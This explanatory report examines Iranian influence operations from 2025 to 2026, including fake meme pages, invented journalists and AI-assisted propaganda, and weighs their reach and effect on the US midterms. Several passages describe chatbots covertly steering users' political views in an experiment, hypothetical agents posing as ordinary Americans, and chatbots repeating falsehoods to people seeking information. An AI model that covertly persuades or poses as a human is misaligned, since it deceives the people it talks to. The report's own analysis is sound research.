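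The network had more than eight times as many Facebook and Instagram accounts as the meme network, yet the only AI use Meta reports is in the profile pictures. Software may well have run some of the amplifier accounts, since liking and sharing are easy to automate. But Iranian operators could evidently manage hundreds of accounts without anything Meta recognised as an agent.

### Nigeria, South Africa and Azerbaijan

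Meta's August report describes two more Iranian networks, neither aimed at Americans. One addressed people in Nigeria and South Africa, with some activity in Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. Its operators laid activist symbols over photographs of local people. They posted in real activist groups on Facebook and used fake accounts to comment on their own posts. About 12,800 accounts followed the network's Pages and about 4,200 followed it on Instagram. According to Meta, the posts supported pro-Hamas activism, attacked Western influence and opposed African governments that were improving relations with Israel. The operators used AI to make the network's polished graphics.

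The other network posed as news outlets in Azerbaijan, Iran's northern neighbour. Its operators gave each outlet a single subject, such as religion or criticism of the European Union, and avoided obvious praise of Iran. An Azerbaijani who distrusted Iran might still follow a page that seemed to be about Islam or local politics. The operators used AI to make images, as well as videos in which invented characters criticised the government. They also kept reserve accounts for when Meta closed the ones in use.

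In March, Meta had described an older network aimed at Azerbaijan. It had been active since 2022 and relied on individual personas with details such as jobs, education and relationship status. Its operators used these personas to argue in the comment sections of real news organisations, including the BBC. Meta traced the network to Azerbaijanis living in Iran and Germany.

The United States and Azerbaijan were each the target of two networks, and in both cases the later network had far fewer accounts but roughly twice as many Instagram followers. The number of accounts fell from 302 to 35 in the American case and from 727 to 111 in the Azerbaijani one. The later operators seem to have put more effort into pages that people wanted to follow, such as memes or local news, and less into invented individuals. The age of the networks can't fully explain the difference, because the older Azerbaijani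 one had been running for years.

Two pairs aren't many, and different people may have run each network. Still, this is the opposite of what you would expect if Iran had used agents mainly to multiply its accounts.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation that got furthest into the ordinary news media used seven invented journalists, who offered opinion pieces about world politics, especially the war, to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls the operation "Bogus Bylines". The first known article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026.

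According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission guidelines, and asked how well the two matched. ChatGPT suggested changes, the operators decided which to accept, and then they asked it for an email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for one of the journalists, "Michael Harrison", who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who searched for the name would have found an apparently established writer.

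One column, by "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. It came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and didn't check who Hoskins was, so the operators had to fool only PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it hadn't known about the deception.

The articles weren't necessarily false. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* has "hoaxes" in its headline, but its examples include an argument about political instability in Israel and pieces about unemployment in America. Mina points out that an article can criticize American policy fairly while hiding who commissioned it. The operators lied about the author, as did the people behind the meme accounts.

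They also wrote social media comments in Persian and English, often minutes apart. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments cast Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an unreliable ally. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) ("Invented Journalists") reports more than two dozen bursts of hostile Persian replies to Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Most comments got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles 4 on a six-point scale of impact and the comments 2. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2.

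Iran Journal adds that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March in connection with an Iranian campaign that Meta had stopped. This was presumably the earlier US network, the main Iranian case in Meta's March report. The dates are consistent, since that network reached Instagram in the same summer that the first article appeared. One shared name is weak evidence, but it suggests that Iranian operators may have used the same persona on social media and in opinion pages.

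OpenAI had closed all the operation's ChatGPT accounts by August, but the latest article came out in October. Editors may have been slow to publish a piece they already had, or the operators may have finished it without ChatGPT. The operation had people who could write drafts for a chatbot to improve, so losing ChatGPT would have slowed it down but not necessarily stopped it.

### What a model's developer can see

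OpenAI learned much more about Bogus Bylines than Meta published about the meme accounts, mainly because it could read the operators' requests. It could see someone asking in Persian for changes to a column that readers saw in English as a freelance writer's work.

A developer can also connect activities that look unrelated from outside. In 2024, Microsoft already knew about some of Storm-2035's websites, but nobody had linked them to the accounts on X and Instagram. OpenAI could link them because the same group of ChatGPT users was writing for both.

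Requests can also reveal what operators tell their bosses or clients. The people behind Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to prepare internal reports on their success, in which they counted the views of the posts they commented on, not of their own comments. If 200 people read a comment under a video with a million views, the report would show a million. OpenAI called these figures misleading. They make more sense if somebody was paying for results, and Johnson reports that the operation resembled a commercial company running campaigns for hire.

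Storm-2035 sought publicity even more boldly. A ChatGPT user in the operation asked for an article claiming that Microsoft's exposure of Storm-2035 proved that Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI found no sign that anyone published it.

In another case, OpenAI banned accounts whose propaganda resembled Storm-2035's. It found that some of the operators worked on propaganda only occasionally and more often asked for help designing lessons in English and Spanish. This suggests that some of Iran's online propagandists may be language teachers who do propaganda as a second job.

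Anthropic's September report drew on the same kind of access. For example, Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked. Other users connected to Iran's security services were doing surveillance rather than propaganda, trying to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts, according to Mina. The operation linked to the MEK, which opposes the Iranian government, was the most agent-like of the Iran-related cases. The state propagandists aren't known to have let Claude run any accounts.

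If the same people had downloaded an open-weight model, the drafts, internal reports and Spanish lessons would have stayed on their own computers. Investigators would have had only what the operators published or sent. That might still have been enough to catch some of them. Mina notes that public information on Hoskins's social media accounts indicated activity from Iran, although Hoskins was supposedly American. But investigators would have found it much harder to establish that one group was behind both seven journalists and the bursts of comments aimed at a television channel.

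Even as the chatbot's developer, OpenAI couldn't identify who was behind Bogus Bylines, because operators have no need to tell a chatbot who is paying them.

This also weakens the claim that the September campaigns were new. Outsiders know in detail about Iranian operations that used ChatGPT or Claude, but much less about any that used a private model, so an earlier Iranian group could have run agents unnoticed. Iran's other known operations used AI mostly for writing and pictures, but that is weaker evidence against earlier use of agents than it seems.

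### What stayed the same and what changed

In all these operations, the operators posed as a source their audience would trust, such as a nurse in Nigeria, a news outlet in Azerbaijan or a student in Atlanta. They also preferred arguments that people were already having, such as those over independence in Scotland and immigration in the United States. Joining an existing argument takes less work, because real people supply most of the anger.

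The audiences were usually small too. Storm-2035's tweets in 2025 typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes. The partial exceptions offered something besides a persona, such as a joke or an article in a real newspaper.

The biggest change was how much of the production AI handled. In 2024 Storm-2035 used ChatGPT to write text, and at least some of its profile pictures in 2025 were apparently copied from the internet. By 2026 Iranian networks were using AI to make portraits, graphics and videos. Recorded Future cites research by the company Cyabra on 47 fake accounts that spread AI videos of American military funerals, grieving families and soldiers in distress. Hundreds of the videos probably came from only two or three prompts. The videos reportedly got more than 40 million views, a large exception to the usual pattern of small audiences.

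Recorded Future concludes that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and cheaper. Its firmest statement is about hacking, where it says AI speeds up what Iranian operators already did "rather than enabling new capabilities". It sees a larger effect in influence operations, where it says the speed and volume of Iranian content have outpaced platforms' ability to moderate it. But that is an increase in output, and Recorded Future doesn't describe a kind of influence operation that Iran couldn't have run before.

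OpenAI similarly said that the operations it disclosed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI compared Iran's fake journalists to "Alice Donovan", an invented reporter from a Russian campaign in 2017.

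This is compatible with the US officials' claim that the campaigns were among the first of their kind. The officials were describing who did the work, whereas Recorded Future and OpenAI were mostly describing the methods. If agents replaced ten employees at an Iranian contractor, an American looking at the memes would notice no difference, but the contractor could run the next campaign for much less money.

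The savings would be fewer staff, a lower cost per account or less time needed to replace a network after a removal. None of these figures is public for the meme network. Most of what Meta has published about it is familiar from Iran's earlier work, including the American personas, the tagging of public figures and the hidden location. The meme pages are a somewhat different format, but people can run them without AI agents. The case for calling the network new therefore depends on the agents.

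## How many people did it reach, and did it change minds?

Meta counted about 79,400 accounts that followed at least one of the Iranian network's 31 Instagram accounts, which is the only published figure for the network's audience. Meta has not said how many people saw the posts, and nobody appears to have measured whether the posts changed anyone's opinion. Other operations and recent experiments on AI persuasion give a rough idea of the effect the posts could have had on an audience this size.

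### What the follower count means

"One or more" means that Meta counted each follower once, even someone who followed five of the meme pages. The follower numbers on the 31 profiles therefore probably added up to more than 79,400.

Some of these followers may have been fake accounts. Operators can buy followers to make a new page look established, or follow their pages from their own accounts, and Meta doesn't say whether it excluded such accounts from its count. It also doesn't say how many followers were in the United States. If all of them were real Americans, they would be fewer than one in 4,000 of the population.

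Instagram chooses what to show each user, so a real follower may have seen a page's memes every day or never again after following it. People who followed none of the pages could also have seen a meme through Instagram's recommendations or from a friend. The number of people who saw the memes could therefore be well below or well above 79,400.

Meta, which has the viewing figures, estimated that the campaign had "moderate" reach. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that it generated "meaningful but limited" engagement, which normally means likes, comments and shares. Meta didn't define these terms. Axios reported that state-backed campaigns usually have low reach and engagement, which suggests that this one did somewhat better than most. It also did better than the earlier Iranian network aimed at Americans, which Meta said had negligible engagement from real communities.

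Engagement is also a poor guide to belief. CREST's *Using social media data to understand the impact of information threats* notes that people share the same content for different reasons and may not believe it. If one person sent a meme about a Republican senator to a friend who would enjoy it, and another sent it to an uncle who wouldn't, Instagram would record two shares.

### Few accounts with many followers

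Dividing followers by accounts shows how unusual the network was among those in Meta's August report.

| Network | Instagram accounts | Instagram followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, aimed at the United States | 31 | 79,400 | about 2,560 |
| Iranian, aimed at Azerbaijan | 96 | 77,200 | about 800 |
| Israeli, working for several clients | 1,044 | 248,000 | about 240 |
| Ukrainian and Bulgarian | 16 | 500 | about 30 |
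| Russian, with the fictitious think tank | 8 | 200 | about 25 |

These averages are rough, because some of the 31 accounts were probably personas with few followers. If one meme page had 60,000 followers, the other 30 accounts would average about 650. If ten pages split the whole audience equally, and nobody followed more than one of them, each would have about 7,900.

Still, the American network had more than ten times as many followers per account as the Israeli one, and the two were built for different purposes. A meme page needs followers because they are the people most likely to see its posts. Most of the Israeli accounts seem to have existed to comment under other posts, where anyone reading the comments could see them. They didn't need followers for that, so the low average doesn't mean the Israeli operation failed.

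None of these figures reveals whether a person or an AI agent chose the Iranian network's jokes.

### Where the network falls on the Breakout Scale

Researchers often compare influence operations by how far their content travels. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which the Brookings Institution published, sorts operations into six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
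2. It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The Iranian network probably belongs in Category Two. Its memes about immigration, the Israel-Palestine conflict and the Republican Party could have appealed to several communities, but Meta reports an audience only on Instagram. If the four Facebook accounts also had real readers, or if the operators reached people on X or TikTok, the network could belong in Category Three.

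The operators were evidently trying to reach a higher category. If a news outlet had shared one of their memes, they would have moved to Category Four, and if a politician had, to Category Five. Meta says that none of their offers of collaboration succeeded. News outlets did cover the network in August and September, but they reported that it was fake rather than sharing its jokes as the work of a student in Atlanta.

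Other ratings show that an operation's category is a poor guide to its size. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put Storm-2035's tweets from 2025 in Category One. OpenAI placed another Iranian operation at the low end of Category Two, although its X account had only 157 followers and followed 895 accounts. The Russian operation with the fictitious think tank had about 200 Instagram followers, but OpenAI rated it at the lower end of Category Three, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. It also ran Telegram channels that reportedly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

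Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale was designed for quick comparisons and lets analysts estimate impact without measuring changes in the audience's behaviour. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six such methods and distinguishes potential impact from effective impact. Analysts infer potential impact from traces such as views and shares. Effective impact means that people thought or acted differently because of the campaign, and establishing it usually requires research on the people themselves. Everything known about the Iranian network's audience concerns potential impact.

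*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 critique, argues that the scale works for campaigns that need wide exposure but misses those that build relationships. If the hypothetical Dana Whitfield spent a year befriending three reporters in Ohio, and one of them started to see hospital closures her way, the operation would still be in Category One because her posts never left one small community. This limitation matters more if agents are running the accounts, because the operator doesn't have to pay people to hold long private conversations.

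### What experiments on AI persuasion found

To learn whether a campaign changed minds, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that audience figures are useful only if they help with that comparison. Experiments allow the comparison by randomly assigning people to different treatments, and two experiments from 2026 tested how well AI persuades.

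For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

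The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the researchers found a small shift on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in its group never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the researchers estimated that opinions shifted less than a fifth as far as among people who had the open conversation. When basic income came up, the covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some participants also sensed what was happening. The covert group rated the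 chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested open persuasion by having AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI increased the amount people donated to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

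The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

An agent posing as an ordinary American would have to accept the same limits on length and speed. If Dana answered a stranger on Instagram with 294 words of statistics in less than a second, the stranger would realise that something was wrong. An agent that wrote short replies at a human pace would lose the advantage that AI had over the debaters. It might still argue as well as a trained champion, but it would need the stranger to stay for several exchanges.

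When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They add that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

### Why memes are different

Both experiments tested arguments about a policy in a written conversation, not memes from fake accounts. A follower of an anti-Republican meme page looks at a picture for a few seconds, probably agrees with it already, and assumes another American made it.

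Some of these differences would make memes less persuasive. A picture contains less argument than even the 54 words in the covert experiment, and someone who already dislikes the Republican Party can't come to dislike it much more. But memes could also be more persuasive, because people chose to follow these pages, may have seen hundreds of posts over several months, and could share them with friends who trusted them. Velez and colleagues found that people whose conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. So repeating a weak message may not add much, though we can't infer much about months of jokes from a few mentions of basic income.

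If every follower were an American voter and the memes had the same 1-point effect as the covert chatbot, about 800 people nationwide would have changed their answer to one question. The real number could be zero, or more than 800 if the memes spread well beyond the followers. To move public opinion noticeably, the network would have needed memes far more persuasive than the chatbot or an audience far larger than Meta's figures suggest.

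### Changing what people talk about

Operators may also care more about what people discuss than about what they think. In the interview published by Jackson and Hendrix, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University told Jackson about a study that measured how real foreign propaganda affected what people discussed. They followed 11 false stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign had paid influencers to spread on X.

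The stories contained unusual details, such as a yacht or jewellery from Cartier. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with a yacht before the Russians did, so the researchers could count the posts that contained both words and compare them with all posts about Zelenskyy. On average, each story accounted for about 8 per cent of posts about him in the week after it appeared.

Linvill said that this can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. The finding shows that a foreign campaign can have a measurable effect without persuading anybody. It doesn't directly apply to the Iranian network, which, as far as anyone knows, had far less help from influencers.

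The method would also be hard to repeat. Americans were already arguing about immigration and Israel, so a few thousand extra posts on those subjects would disappear among millions of others. To trace the Iranian memes, researchers would need a distinctive phrase or picture from them, and Meta hasn't published one.

### The fears and the midterms

Adelson reported fears in Washington that foreign governments would use AI agents to target the midterms. A month later, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Drozdiak that AI could help foreign operators plan campaigns, choose audiences and interfere more effectively. He called this "a significant evolution in the threat".

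Most of what researchers described in the final weeks was more familiar. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics they had used in earlier elections. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Brandt, Council on Foreign Relations) describes one prominent case that did involve AI. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. AI chatbots from Google and Microsoft then repeated the falsehoods to people who had come to them for information, so the story could reach those people without fake accounts run by agents.

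The worst fears seemed not to have come true after the vote. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported experts' view that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust, which are harder to measure than votes. Open Measures' *After the Vote* (2026), from a company that monitors social media, found many rumours about election fraud but no disruptive action on the streets because of them. The rumours weakened after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The company was monitoring election threats in general, so its findings don't establish how much foreign activity there was.

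Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted. The Iranian memes had attacked Republicans, but that doesn't show they contributed to the result. Democrats gained support among several large groups of voters at once. Meta had also announced the network's removal nearly ten weeks before election day, so much of any effect the memes had on opinions might have worn off by then.

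So far, no published evidence appears to link AI agents run by Iran, or by any other foreign government, to the outcome of the midterms. But the US government was also doing less to look for such campaigns and tell the public about them. In 2024, CISA ran an election war room and briefed reporters every few hours. The day before the 2026 vote, the New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent" (quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). In October, DiMolfetta had reported that federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, 2026).

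A fuller official account could take a long time. US intelligence agencies finished a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but its main findings became public only in September 2026, through unnamed sources. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agencies concluded Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns but found no evidence that any of them had successfully interfered. If an assessment of the 2026 midterms takes as long to emerge, its findings will become public in the second half of 2028, shortly before the presidential election.
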